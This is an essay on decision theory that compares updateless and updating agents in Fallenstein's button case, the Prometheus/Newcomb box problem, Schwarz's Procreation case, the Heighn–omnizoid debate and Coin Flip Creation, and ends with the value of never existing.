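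An agent that follows PBDT may instead accept that she can't save humanity and want only to be absent from the world where it dies out. If she is disposed to press the button, Omega will usually give her one in the flourishing world and none in the other. She doesn't care about the other world unless she has a button there, so losing 1 to exist mainly in the flourishing world seems worthwhile to her.

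A reader suspected that this way of thinking would lead to "quantum suicide", a scheme in which a gambler arranges to die in every branch of reality where she loses a bet. PBDT as Fallenstein defines it doesn't support that, because an agent that follows it ignores only the worlds in which nobody is in her position to make the choice. The gambler is alive when she agrees to the scheme, so she has to count her death in the branches where she loses.

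Another reader thought that pressing the button was correct, at least for anyone who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, people who act in a certain way tend to find themselves in good situations. But a policy of taking only box B leads Omega to put a million dollars in it, which makes the agent richer on average across all the worlds, whereas a policy of pressing changes only which worlds have a button in them. So someone who could choose her policies before the story began would commit to taking only box B and to not pressing.

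Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who leave the extra $1,000 in box A end up richer, but this is true only if the comparison includes everyone, even those who found box B empty. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both come out ahead. Likewise, pressers do far better than non-pressers among people with buttons, but slightly worse when everyone is included. A defender of UDT can therefore consistently recommend leaving box A and not pressing, because both recommendations come from counting everyone.

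### The value of not being there

PBDT has another problem, which doesn't appear in the button case. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius, have no natural zero. Adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, so it shouldn't change what she does.

Suppose that Omega, whose predictions are never wrong, will create an agent if and only if it predicts that she would press a certain button. The world is worth 10 with her in it and 12 without her. An agent that follows PBDT scores pressing at 10. She scores not pressing at 0 instead of 12, because she would never exist if she wouldn't press, so she presses. Subtracting 20 from both utilities makes the world worth −10 with her and −8 without her, which describes the same preferences. But pressing now scores −10 and not pressing still scores 0, so she doesn't press. An agent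 that follows SUDT compares 10 with 12, or −10 with −8, and doesn't press in either case.

In general, adding a constant k to every utility raises a policy's PBDT score by k times the probability that the agent exists under that policy. This doesn't change how policies rank when the probability is the same for all of them, which is why the problem doesn't show up in the button case. But the probability differs greatly between policies in the transparent Newcomb problem, if we count an agent as existing only where she sees two full boxes. Leaving A then scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010, so the agent leaves A, as an updateless agent would. But if we subtract $2,000,000 from every utility, the scores become −$990,000 and −$9,990, and she takes both.

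A defender of PBDT could choose a value for absence, d, and shift it along with the other utilities. The agent in the creation story would then press if d was below 10, on the scale where the story's values are 10 and 12. This makes her choices consistent, but she needs a basis for choosing d. If she used 12, the value she actually gives the world without her, she would just be following SUDT, and no ordinary account of updating supplies another value. Fallenstein considers this the main reason to doubt that PBDT captures anyone's intuitions about updating. No choice of d would help with the original button either, since it would add 0.5d to both scores.

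She might instead say that PBDT describes her preferences rather than a way of updating, because she doesn't care about worlds where she is absent. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein replied to a reader that what an agent values is part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't correct it. An agent with those preferences should put them into her utility function and follow SUDT, and she will press the button. But the preferences would be strange, because she would have to be indifferent to what happens to a woman who was exactly like her until five seconds ago and differs only in that Omega didn't hand her a button. Fallenstein doubts that anyone is like that. Dai asked about an agent who cares less about worlds where she is absent but isn't completely indifferent to them, which is easier to imagine in a real person.

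NBDT avoids the problem with constants, because adding k to every utility adds k to every policy's score. However, its formula divides by the probability that the agent exists. In the creation story with a perfect predictor, an agent who wouldn't press exists in no possible world. The score for not pressing is therefore 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare pressing with not pressing.

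If Omega occasionally makes mistakes, the agent can score each policy, but the comparison is no more useful. If Omega is wrong 1 time in 100, an agent that would press usually exists, while one that wouldn't press exists only when Omega errs. Either way, the world is worth 10 if she exists, so NBDT scores both policies at 10. Under the prior, though, pressing is worth 10.02 and not pressing is worth 11.98. NBDT gives the agent no reason to prefer the better world because she doesn't exist in it.

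### Excluding fewer worlds

Fallenstein mentions one other way to update. The agent could exclude only the worlds where she would not exist under any policy available to her. She would then consider all the remaining worlds when evaluating each policy.

With this narrower rule, she doesn't press in the button case. Each of the four worlds contains the button under one policy or the other, so she excludes none and gets the same scores as SUDT, 499.5 and 500. In the creation story, she keeps the only world, compares 10 with 12, and doesn't press. She also leaves A in the transparent Newcomb problem, since she would see two full boxes under one policy if the predictor is right and under the other if the predictor is wrong. Because she uses the same worlds for every policy, adding a constant can't change her choice.

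So the narrower rule does much better than NBDT and PBDT. An agent who follows it updates on observations that no choice of hers could have affected, and otherwise reasons as an updateless agent does. She still refuses to pay Nesov's mugger, because once the coin has landed tails, no choice of hers could have made the same conversation happen on heads. Someone who thinks it is foolish both to pay the mugger and to press the button might think this rule gets both cases right.

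Fallenstein dismissed the rule in a couple of sentences as ad hoc and objected that it makes an agent's choice depend on which actions are on the list. The biased coin shows that this objection is strong. When the agent hears that the coin landed heads and can choose only A or B, she uses the narrower rule to exclude the tails world, where she would never hear this whatever she chose, and so she chooses A.

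Now suppose there is a third option, C, which leads Omega to destroy humanity. If the coin lands tails and Omega has predicted C, it will falsely announce "heads" before destroying humanity. C is worth nothing in either world, so an agent who wants humanity to survive would never choose it. But there is now a policy under which she hears "heads" in the tails world, so she can no longer exclude that world. A now scores 0.001 and B scores 0.999, so adding C has switched her choice from A to B.

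A defender could say that adding C changes what the announcement means, since Omega might now make it after the coin has landed tails. But Omega would lie only to someone who was going to choose C, so an agent who is sure she won't choose C learns as much from hearing "heads" as she did without C. If she thinks it was reasonable to ignore the tails world before C was added, she has no good reason to stop ignoring it now.

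The rule is also hard to apply outside a thought experiment because it depends on a list of possible actions. People can do countless strange things, and a predictor might have acted differently if it had foreseen some of them. If an agent lists every conceivable action, she may be able to exclude few worlds, but if she lists only the sensible ones, her choice depends on which actions she counts as sensible.

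### Updating without treating the choice as evidence

In Fallenstein's case, each updating agent that presses the button updates on holding it and compares her options using different probabilities for humanity's fate. She uses a 99% chance that humanity flourished for pressing and a 1% chance for not pressing. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can update on holding the button and still use the same probability for both options.

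Suppose that before she woke up, she thought there was a probability r that she would press if she had a button. When she gets one, her probability that humanity has flourished becomes

q = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r).

She then asks what each option would bring about. Neither can change humanity's fate, so she uses q for both. Pressing is worth 1,000q − 1 and not pressing is worth 1,000q, so she doesn't press, whatever q is.

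More simply, her argument is that not pressing is better by 1 whether humanity flourished or died out. This kind of argument is valid only when the states are independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two states, passing and not passing, and not studying seems better in both because it is more fun. The student's argument fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

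Pressing the button has no effect on humanity's fate, so a follower of CDT treats the two as independent. But once the agent has updated on holding a button, learning that she will press is strong evidence that humanity flourished. If she then follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn of, so she presses.

Followers of EDT can try to avoid this by modifying their theory. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for when evidential reasoning misleads an agent. The agent looks for a feature of her situation that matters to her and is correlated with her act, but that her act doesn't cause or prevent. She then holds that feature fixed and checks whether she still prefers the same act. In the button case, the obvious feature is humanity's fate. When she holds it fixed, not pressing is better, so the test shows that the argument for pressing is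 misleading.

The drawback of this solution is that the test gives the same result in Newcomb's problem, according to the paper itself. Taking both boxes does better when the agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. Fallenstein and the other defenders of UDT think that taking both boxes is a mistake, so they can't use the test to explain what is wrong with pressing.

But they don't need it, because an agent can follow EDT without updating. Before she knows whether she has a button, learning that she has a policy of pressing doesn't change the probability that humanity flourished, which stays at one half. So she expects pressing to be worth 499.5 and not pressing 500, and decides not to press. She goes wrong only if she both updates on holding the button and treats her choice as evidence.

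Someone could also accept the combination and press the button. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends agents that both update on their own situation and choose evidentially. It starts from someone who finds EDT attractive when she has nothing to learn from her own position, and finds certain rules for updating on her position attractive when she has nothing to decide. She gets confused only when a problem requires both. Applied to the button, this approach can make pressing look less absurd. A woman holding the button who learns that she is about to press it has excellent news about humanity, and she isn't mistaken about any of the probabilities.

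But she wouldn't have wanted this in advance. If Omega had explained the rules in 2014, she would have agreed that a policy of pressing was worth 0.5 less than a policy of not pressing, and she would have given up anything worth up to 0.5 to bind herself not to press. When she wakes up with a button, she learns that Omega predicted one thing or the other, which she knew all along might happen, and abandons her plan. Those who defend the combination have to say that it is rational to make a plan, learn nothing unexpected, and then break it at a loss. An agent that updates and follows CDT has no such conflict here, since she prefers not to press both before and after she updates.

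So the button case counts against a particular combination. Fallenstein concluded more broadly that trying to update in general is hopeless, arguing that no known method did better than NBDT, PBDT and the narrower rule. This leaves out the causal method, which gets the button case right. Cases like the biased coin are a stronger challenge to updating for a follower of CDT, who updates on "heads" and chooses A whether or not she treats her choice as evidence.

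People who reject CDT because of Newcomb's problem might still want to update. Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in UDT, and an agent could accept one without the other. She could reject policy selection and update in the ordinary way, but still reason as if she were setting her algorithm's output. When she considers pressing, she supposes that her algorithm's output is "press" and works out what would follow. Omega's prediction would be different, but humanity's fate would not, since it doesn't depend on the prediction. She therefore uses the same q for both options and doesn't press. Awkwardly, she has to imagine having a button in a world where humanity died out and Omega correctly predicted that she would press, although Omega's rules guarantee that she would have no button there.

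The causal reply is less successful if pressing can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent gains 5 by pressing if humanity flourished and loses 1 if it died out. Under the prior, a policy of pressing is then worth 0.495 × 5 − 0.005 × 1 = 2.47 more than not pressing, so an agent that follows SUDT presses. An agent that updates and follows CDT compares an expected gain of 5q with an expected loss of 1 − q, so it presses only if q is above 1/6.

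But q depends on r, the probability she gave to pressing before she woke up. If she was almost sure she would press, q is close to 0.99, so she presses. If she was almost sure she wouldn't, q is close to 0.01 and pressing has an expected value of about −0.94, so she doesn't press. In both cases, her prediction about herself is correct. Two agents with the same desires and the same prior about humanity and Omega can therefore choose differently, and the one who doesn't press is worse off by her own earlier standards.

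The agent who doesn't press has the probabilities right. Since she wouldn't press, Omega has almost certainly given her the button because humanity died out, and she would almost certainly lose 1 by pressing. She goes wrong by treating the kind of person she is as settled before she chooses. This did no harm in the original button case, because not pressing was better whatever had happened to humanity. When the better choice depends on what happened, an agent who updates on holding the button must first predict her own choice, and a pessimistic prediction can be self-fulfilling.

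## Should an agent choose so that it would have been created?

The woman in Fallenstein's story is alive in 2100 whether or not Omega hands her a button. *You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a case in which the agent's existence depends on a prediction. Omega offers the agent two boxes with $100 in each. The agent may take both or only Box B, and the choice has no other consequences. Before the agent chooses, Omega reveals that a god called Prometheus created the agent. Prometheus had a large stock of blueprints for human embryos, and he predicted from each one what the person would do when offered these boxes. If he predicted that the person would take only Box B, he created the embryo. Otherwise he never used the blueprint. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

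Let p be the probability that Prometheus guesses correctly, and let v be how much more the agent values existing, before it gets any money, than never existing. Never existing then counts as zero. An agent that would take only Box B exists if Prometheus guesses right, and an agent that would take both exists only if he guesses wrong. From the prior, the policies are worth:

- Take only Box B: p(v + 100).
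- Take both: (1 − p)(v + 200).

If p is 0.9 and v is $1,000, taking only Box B is worth $990 and taking both boxes is worth $120, so an updateless agent takes only Box B and leaves $100 behind. At this accuracy, it makes the same choice unless v is below −$87.50. If v is below −$100, even the money in Box B wouldn't make up for having to exist, so the agent takes both boxes to make its own creation less likely. HonoreDB suspected that most people prefer a universe with them in it, which would make v positive. For someone who values existing at more than $2,350, taking only Box B is the better policy even if Prometheus is right just 51% of the time.

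An agent that updates on its own existence stops considering the unused blueprints. It compares v + 100 with v + 200 and takes both boxes. It does so under both CDT and EDT, because its choice can't cause it to exist or give it new evidence about whether it exists. Fallenstein's narrower rule gives the updateless answer here, as it does in the transparent Newcomb problem.

One reader of HonoreDB's post objected that embryos can't think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed Prometheus's filter and can safely take both boxes. Another reader asked whether the transparent Newcomb problem would be different if Omega had filled the boxes before the player's birth. It's hard to see why it would. Someone who leaves the $1,000 in that problem can't justify taking both of Prometheus's boxes just because Prometheus made his decision a long time ago.

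A third reader, Aris Katsaris, proposed a version with higher stakes. Suppose the agent must choose between a million dollars and a horrible self-mutilation, and Prometheus creates only people he predicts will choose the mutilation. Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there might be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one who doesn't, but Katsaris already knows which kind of person he is, and his concern is for himself. An updateless agent would mutilate itself if existing were worth slightly more to it than avoiding the mutilation, because the policy of taking the million leaves it only 1 chance in 10,000 of existing. It would then give up almost everything that makes its life worth having, compared with $100 in the original problem.

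### A father who faced the same choice

Katsaris doesn't want to give something up for what he already has. Schwarz makes the same complaint about FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His example is a blackmail case much like the one in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, except that the victim can escape ruin by paying just $1 and the blackmailer occasionally predicts wrongly. An FDT agent again refuses to pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant, since not being threatened is no longer an option.

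FDT agents are less stubborn than this suggests. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin would cost the victim $100,000. He threatens only people he expects to pay, but he mispredicts a fraction e of people. A policy of refusing then costs $100,000e on average and a policy of paying costs 1 − e dollars, so an FDT agent refuses only if e is below 1 in 100,001. A reader told Schwarz that FDT agents will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz answered that they will still refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough, which is sufficient for the objection.

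Schwarz's Procreation case has no predictor. A woman is deciding whether to have children. She is certain that they would make her life miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If she follows FDT too, she considers what would be true if FDT recommended having no children. Her father would probably have had none, and she wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends that she have children. A woman who follows CDT, but whose father followed FDT, stays childless and has a much better life.

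Procreation is in one way a harder case for FDT than the Prometheus problem. Schwarz suggests imagining an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well. If Prometheus were going to inspect the blueprint, the engineer would design a person who takes only Box B, because the design affects whether Prometheus uses it. But the engineer would design the daughter in Procreation to refuse to have children, because nothing about her affects what her father did. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count the effects of an agent's own dispositions, but an FDT agent also considers how other people would have acted if FDT had recommended something else.

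Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends FDT against this case. Elsewhere Heighn puts numbers on it. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the daughter, a life with them is worth $100,000, and never existing is worth nothing. The probability that her father chose as she does is 0.99. For a follower of FDT, the options are then worth:

- Have children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000.
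- Don't have children: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The daughter has children, but this result depends on how closely the two choices match. If the probability of a match is q, having children is better only when 100,000q > 1,000,000(1 − q), which requires q to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. If q were 0.8, having children would be worth $80,000 and not having them $200,000. Schwarz says only that there is a significant probability that the daughter wouldn't exist if FDT advised against children. With Heighn's values, that isn't enough to favor having children, because her chance of existing must be more than ten times as high under a policy of having children as under a policy of not having them.

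Heighn's main reply is that Procreation is unfair to FDT. Suppose two women would both refuse to have children, one because she follows FDT and FDT recommends refusing, the other because she follows CDT. The first would almost certainly not exist, since her father would also have followed FDT and refused, while the second almost certainly would, since her father followed a different theory. They make the same choice but fare differently because of the theory they follow, just as they would if a demon punished anyone who believed in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to problems where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, and Procreation isn't one of them. Schwarz doesn't think this restriction is neutral. A causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair as well, since the agent's payoff depends partly on the contents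 of a box, which the agent can't control.

To show how easily one could rig a case the other way, Heighn supposes that the father followed CDT, and claims that followers of FDT would then live happily without children while followers of CDT wouldn't exist. This is a mistake, because it keeps the father's choice fixed for one child and lets it vary for the other. A father who follows CDT doesn't have children, whichever theory his child would have followed. So neither child exists unless he slips up, in which case both children stay childless and do equally well.

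Heighn's revised case, Procreation*, is better. In it, the daughter knows that her father followed the same decision theory as she does, whichever that is. Consider 1,000 possible daughters who follow FDT and 1,000 who follow CDT, with Heighn's values and the same 0.99. Of the FDT followers, 990 exist, and each has a miserable life worth $100,000. Of the CDT followers, 10 exist, and each has a happy life worth $1,000,000. If we average over all the possible daughters, FDT followers get $99,000 and CDT followers get $10,000. If we average over only those who exist, FDT followers get $100,000 and CDT followers get $1,000,000.

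Heighn uses the first average and concludes that FDT wins. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, by the philosopher Ian Wells, provides a reason to use the second by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. FDT followers in Procreation* have a far better opportunity, since nearly all of them get to live, but among people with that opportunity, they make the decision that leaves them worse off. Heighn could answer that the opportunity results from the same decision, made a generation earlier.

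The same argument arose over the transparent Newcomb problem, but there the people who find a box empty exist and can regret it. The first average in Procreation* includes 990 CDT followers who never exist, each counted as having received nothing. Someone who thinks never existing is no loss to anybody can agree that the extra $1,000 isn't worth taking in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to have children in Procreation*.

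Several of Schwarz's readers doubted that the case is coherent. If the father followed FDT and had children although they made him miserable, he must have had a reason. If his reason was that his own father had faced the same choice, the grandfather needs a reason as well, and so on back. Some first member of the family must have owed his existence to something else. If he knew this, he would have compared $1,000,000 with $100,000 and stayed childless, and the family would have ended with him. Schwarz replied that he never said the father did face the same choice, only that the daughter has reason to believe so. That makes the story possible, but a daughter who follows the reasoning back through her ancestors will realise that at least one of them had children for some reason other than hers, and she should then be less confident that her father reasoned as she does. Heighn's stipulated 0.99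 is much easier to accept for a single prediction than for a family.

### Already existing

In the same debate, the blogger omnizoid argues for Katsaris's view. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* describes a being that creates people only if it predicts that they will cut off their own legs. These people would rather keep their legs, but would rather lose them than never exist. Heighn accepts that a follower of FDT cuts off her legs. omnizoid finds this crazy because she already exists, so the probability that she doesn't exist is zero whatever she does now. omnizoid grants that it would have been useful to be the kind of person who does it, but thinks this only shows that irrational people sometimes get rewards.

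Heighn answers that the agent's decision procedure makes the decision twice, once in her own head and once in the head of the being considering whether to create her. If the procedure decides in the being's head to keep her legs, the being doesn't create her. omnizoid replies that people make decisions only after they exist.

Another critic made the point about Procreation* more carefully. The daughter can't be unsure whether she exists. At most, she can be unsure how many branches of reality contain someone like her, so Heighn can claim that FDT wins only by showing that she should care about that number. A person might well not care, since she would be giving up $900,000 to make people like herself more common across reality, and she would never meet them.

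Heighn gave two answers. One is that the daughter may not exist, because her procedure runs first in her father and again in her only if it outputs "have children" the first time. The other is that if we assume she exists, she has hardly anything left to decide, because her father must have had children and she necessarily does what he did.

The second answer works only if the match is perfect. At 0.99, ten of the thousand CDT followers exist and are childless, so a woman who knows that she exists can still choose either way. The first answer confuses a procedure with a person. When the procedure runs in the father, the person deciding is the father, who certainly exists. As in the biased-coin case, the woman has reason for real doubt if the being in omnizoid's story predicts by running conscious simulations, since she might be one of them. One of omnizoid's readers thought the whole dispute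 depended on this. But that doubt doesn't arise in the father's case, because he makes up his own mind without simulating his daughter.

Heighn could take Fallenstein's position instead of giving either answer. On that view, omnizoid is right about what the woman knows but wrong about which worlds she should consider when she chooses. People disagree about the same thing in the counterfactual mugging.

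Another reader asked omnizoid why he didn't use Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already safe in town when she has to pay. omnizoid replied that he could, but that the hitchhiker, unlike someone created because of a prediction, had an earlier chance to try to be rational.

### Evolution in the place of Prometheus

HonoreDB invented Prometheus to prepare for an argument about real people. If someone asks why a knife has a handle, a natural answer is that it lets people hold the knife without cutting themselves. Taken literally, this explains the handle by something that happens after the knife is made. The answer is shorthand for saying that the maker chose a design that would be useful. HonoreDB argued that people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem should read such answers more literally. For them, the box contains a million dollars because they aren't going to take the other one. On this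 view, a person likewise exists because she is going to have lots of children, since natural selection favours designs that have many descendants.

If an agent should choose so that it would have been created, then anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem also has a reason to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or violence. She should weigh this reason against her other values, and let it override them all only if never having existed would be infinitely bad. HonoreDB didn't want anybody to act on the argument and asked readers to refute it.

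Most of them began by pointing out that evolution doesn't predict anyone's choices. Prometheus considered what each person would do with the boxes, but natural selection leaves more copies of the genes whose carriers have reproduced. A person who stays childless will have no descendants, but her choice doesn't affect her own birth. HonoreDB replied that a predictor doesn't need a mind. Suppose that instead of predicting, Omega has found the past player of Newcomb's problem who most resembles the agent, and has put a million dollars in the box if and only if that player took one box. If the agent and this player choose alike 95% of the time, taking one box is worth $950,000 on average and taking both is worth $51,000, the same as with a predictor who is right 95% of the time. HonoreDB thought evolution might be like this, with a person's ancestors as the past players.

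Other readers answered that a person's ancestors differ from Omega's past player because she knows what her ancestors did. Since she exists, they all reproduced, so she already has what her choice is meant to secure. HonoreDB replied that the same logic would lead her to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, where she can see that the million is there. This is correct, so only people who reject UDT can use the objection, and it is sufficient for them.

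Another reader thought that HonoreDB had chosen the wrong comparison. In the smoking lesion puzzle, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Under a simple version of EDT, she shouldn't, because her choice counts as evidence and smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, she should smoke, because the output of her decision procedure doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that the lesion must work by making people want to smoke, so once she notices that she wants to, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

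In the reader's comparison, defying one's instincts and having few children corresponds to smoking. The lesion corresponds to genes that make people inclined to defy their instincts, and the cancer to a lower chance of having been born. A person who has few children may learn that she carries such genes, but her choice doesn't give them to her ancestors. So an agent that smokes in the lesion problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem can ignore HonoreDB's argument.

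Someone objected that the lesion affects only an urge, which a person can notice and overrule, whereas having children depends on her final decision, like the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. But that decision affects whether she passes on her genes, while her existence depends on whether her ancestors passed on theirs. In that respect the comparison with the lesion holds, unless her ancestors decided whether to have children by the same reasoning she is now using.

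That condition determines how strong HonoreDB's argument is. Suppose that a person's existence is worth v to her, that a policy of having many children would reduce this value by c, and that her prior probability of existing is a under this policy and b under the alternative. The policy is better if a(v − c) is greater than bv, or equivalently if c is less than v(1 − b/a). If her ancestors' choices didn't depend on her reasoning, a would equal b and she should give up nothing. Even a weak dependence could matter if it applied to every generation. If not wanting children would have made each of 1,000 successive ancestors 0.1% less likely to reproduce, b would be about 37% of a, and she should be willing to give up as much as about 63% of what her existence is worth to her.

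There is little reason to think that any such dependence exists. As several readers noted, her ancestors had never heard of Newcomb's problem. They had children for other reasons or for none, so they wouldn't have reached the conclusion she reaches by thinking about decision theory. HonoreDB answered such objections by describing the choice more abstractly, since people could always have reasoned their way out of having children somehow. But the more abstract the description, the less it has in common with her actual reasoning. One reader imagined a planet where the argument might succeed. Conditions there had stayed the same for an enormous number of generations, and each generation started without records of the last. If people there had considered HonoreDB's argument in every generation, and only those it persuaded had left descendants, somebody living there now would have to take it seriously.

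### Parents and designers

Parents resemble Prometheus more than evolution does, because they can look ahead. HonoreDB thought that many people must have parents who were justifiably confident about how their child would turn out and wouldn't have had the child otherwise, and that a few of these parents would have had repugnant expectations. Suppose a couple had a child only because they expected her to take over the family farm, and they guessed this partly by imagining what they would want in her place. Say her probability of existing was 0.80 if she would take over the farm and 0.76 if she wouldn't. By the formula above, an updateless daughter should take over the farm even if doing so costs her up to 5% of what her existence is worth to her. If she values her existence at $1,000,000, that is $50,000, a large amount given how poor her parents' guess was.

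The dependence is probably weaker than that in most families. Before a child is conceived, her parents know nothing about her in particular. They base their expectations on themselves and on children in general, and would expect the same of any child they might have had. The daughter's decision makes a difference only if their guess somehow follows her reasoning.

HonoreDB also remarked that the argument suggests a marvellous trick for building an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. If the designers would build the system only if they predicted that it would follow their intentions, an updateless system that valued its own existence would have a reason to follow them. The trick relies on the system valuing having existed and taking the updateless view of a decision the designers have already made.

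A designer can also make an agent act in a certain way without predicting anything. Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) describes a case called Coin Flip Creation. Omega offers the agent the standard Newcomb boxes, one with $1,000 in it and one opaque, and explains that it created the agent after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the opaque box and created an agent that would take only that box. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and created an agent that would take both. The agent doesn't know how Omega ensured its choice. Omega may have given it a particular decision theory, or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

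Treutlein argues that the agent should take only the opaque box, as EDT recommends. Everyone who does so gets the million, because taking one box shows that the coin landed heads. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the coin has already landed. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also recommends taking both, since the coin toss isn't a computation that shares the agent's reasoning. Treutlein wasn't sure what an updateless agent would do. Omega creates somebody whichever way the coin lands, so taking only the opaque box can't be a way of getting created, unless "the agent" means only someone with a particular decision theory that Omega would never install on tails.

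A reader answered with a story about three teachers. Omega tosses the coin six times and creates a child each time, three on heads and three on tails. A teacher of CDT, a teacher of EDT and a teacher of an FDT-like theory each bring up one heads child and one tails child. When the children choose, both of those taught EDT try to take one box. The heads child succeeds, but the tails child mysteriously takes both and gets only the $1,000. The other two pairs get the same results. The theory a child learns makes no difference to what the child receives, so the heads children's success does not count in favor of EDT.

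Treutlein replied that Omega might work by determining which theory a child finds convincing, in which case nobody would find herself unable to act on her decision. A person might reject EDT, for example, because the coin landed tails. This makes the story more plausible, but if Omega has fixed which arguments will persuade each child, the teachers' advice about the boxes still can't help any of them. Treutlein points out that physics also determines what people do in Newcomb's problem, but there the contents of the box depend on what the agent's reasoning leads her to choose, whereas in Coin Flip Creation the coin determines both the reasoning and the contents.

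In a second version, Omega makes the agent in the same way, then simulates its choice and fills the box accordingly. Treutlein expects an updateless agent to take one box here, and finds this odd because the coin, the choice and the money are correlated exactly as in the first version. An updateless agent can reply that the reason for the correlation matters. But if the coin completely determines the choice, the agent is no freer in the second version than in the first, so it is hard to see how having a better reason to take one box helps it.

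William MacAskill raises a similar worry in an argument quoted by omnizoid. Suppose a lesion both makes people take one box and somehow puts money in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody examines people for the lesion and puts money in the boxes of those who have it. If this person counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box. MacAskill thinks it absurd for the right choice to depend on whether the chain of causes runs through an agent. Heighn denies that FDT recommends taking one box in the second case, because the prediction would have to depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and somebody who looks only at a lesion isn't working out what that procedure will output. omnizoid replies that a person who examines a brain to learn what it will decide is working that out, even if she uses a shortcut.

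In the Prometheus problem, the right choice depends on how Prometheus made his guess from the blueprints, which are all he has. If he worked out how each person would think about the boxes, his guess depends on the agent's reasoning, and an updateless agent should take only Box B. If he only looked for a gene that usually goes with taking one box, the agent has the gene whatever it decides, and it might as well take both.

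Treutlein discusses an intermediate case, an earlier problem by Caspar Oesterheld in which Omega decides whether to fill the box by checking the agent for a gene associated with taking both boxes. Dai argued that an updateless agent could still take one box if Omega had discovered the association by studying people. Updateless people would all take one box whatever their genes, so Omega's study would associate their genes with one-boxing. Prometheus's guess could therefore depend on the agent's reasoning even if he examined only genes, provided he had learned what the genes mean from people who reasoned in the same way.

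LessWrong readers have also discussed a case in which either of two agents might create the other. Omega gives an agent a device that would create Bob, an unpleasant man who doesn't exist. In worlds where Bob exists and the agent doesn't, Bob has such a device too, and he would create the agent if and only if the agent would create him. Suppose the agent's life is worth Y without Bob and Y − X with him. If the two kinds of world are equally probable, a policy of creating Bob has an expected value of Y − X and a policy of refusing has an expected value of ½Y, so the agent should create Bob if X is less than ½Y.

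One reader objected that the two kinds of world aren't equally probable. Bob must reason about this particular agent, so a full description of Bob must contain a description of the agent, and more complicated beings should get a lower prior. If Bob's worlds are 1,000 times less probable, the agent should create him only if X is less than 1/1,001 of Y. The same reader pointed out that there could also be an anti-Bob, who would create the agent only if it refused to create Bob. If anti-Bob is about as probable as Bob, they cancel out, and the agent has no reason to accommodate either.

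## What value should an agent give to worlds in which it never exists?

The calculations about Prometheus, Procreation and Bob all set the value of never existing at zero and measured the value of the agent's life relative to that. UDT doesn't justify this choice. An agent that follows UDT needs a utility for every world, including worlds in which it never exists, but the theory doesn't specify what those utilities should be. An agent that updates on its own existence avoids the problem because it discards those worlds before calculating.

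An impartial agent values a world in which she never exists as she values any other, by what happens in it. Suppose Omega tossed a fair coin before a woman's conception. It landed tails, so she came to exist, and Omega now asks her for $100. On heads she would never have existed, and Omega would have given $10,000 to a stranger if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. If she is impartial and thinks a dollar does the same good whoever has it, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more to her than a policy of refusing, so she pays.

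If she is selfish, she cares only about how her own life goes, and all that matters to her about the heads world is that she isn't in it. Let L be the value of her life to her, and d the value she gives to never existing. The policies are then worth:

- Pay: ½(L − 100) + ½d.
- Refuse: ½L + ½d.

She refuses, whatever d is. So if a selfish agent's policy can't affect whether it exists, following UDT leads it to ignore worlds in which it never exists, just as updating on its existence would.

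Prometheus's boxes are different because the policy affects whether the agent exists. In that problem, v equals L − d, and a selfish agent can't calculate it without comparing existing with never existing.

### Can it be better for somebody to exist?

A selfish agent wants whatever is best for itself, so it might try to find d by asking whether existing is better for it than never existing. John Broome argued in 1999 that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) set out his argument in *The Value of Existence* before criticising it. If it is better for a person that she lives than that she never lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for, so it can't be better for her that she lives. By the same reasoning, it can't be worse for someone to exist, however miserable she is.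 Jan Narveson had made a related point in 1967, when he asked whether a happy child is happier than he was before he was born.

If Broome is right, no value of d is correct for a selfish agent. A life with an extra $200 is better for her than the same life with an extra $100. If never existing were as good for her as the life with $100, it would be worse for her than the life with $200, and Broome's argument rules that out. She therefore can't rank the two policies in the Prometheus problem from the prior, and has no objection to either. She can still compare one life with another, and a life in which she takes both boxes is better by $100. Someone who thinks it foolish to leave the money for the sake of having been created could accept both Broome's argument and UDT, and take both boxes.

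However, utility in decision theory measures what an agent wants, which needn't be what is good for it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that Broome himself accepts that a person may prefer one history of the world to another that doesn't contain her. So even if his argument is sound, an agent can have a value for d, as long as it doesn't derive that value from its own interests.

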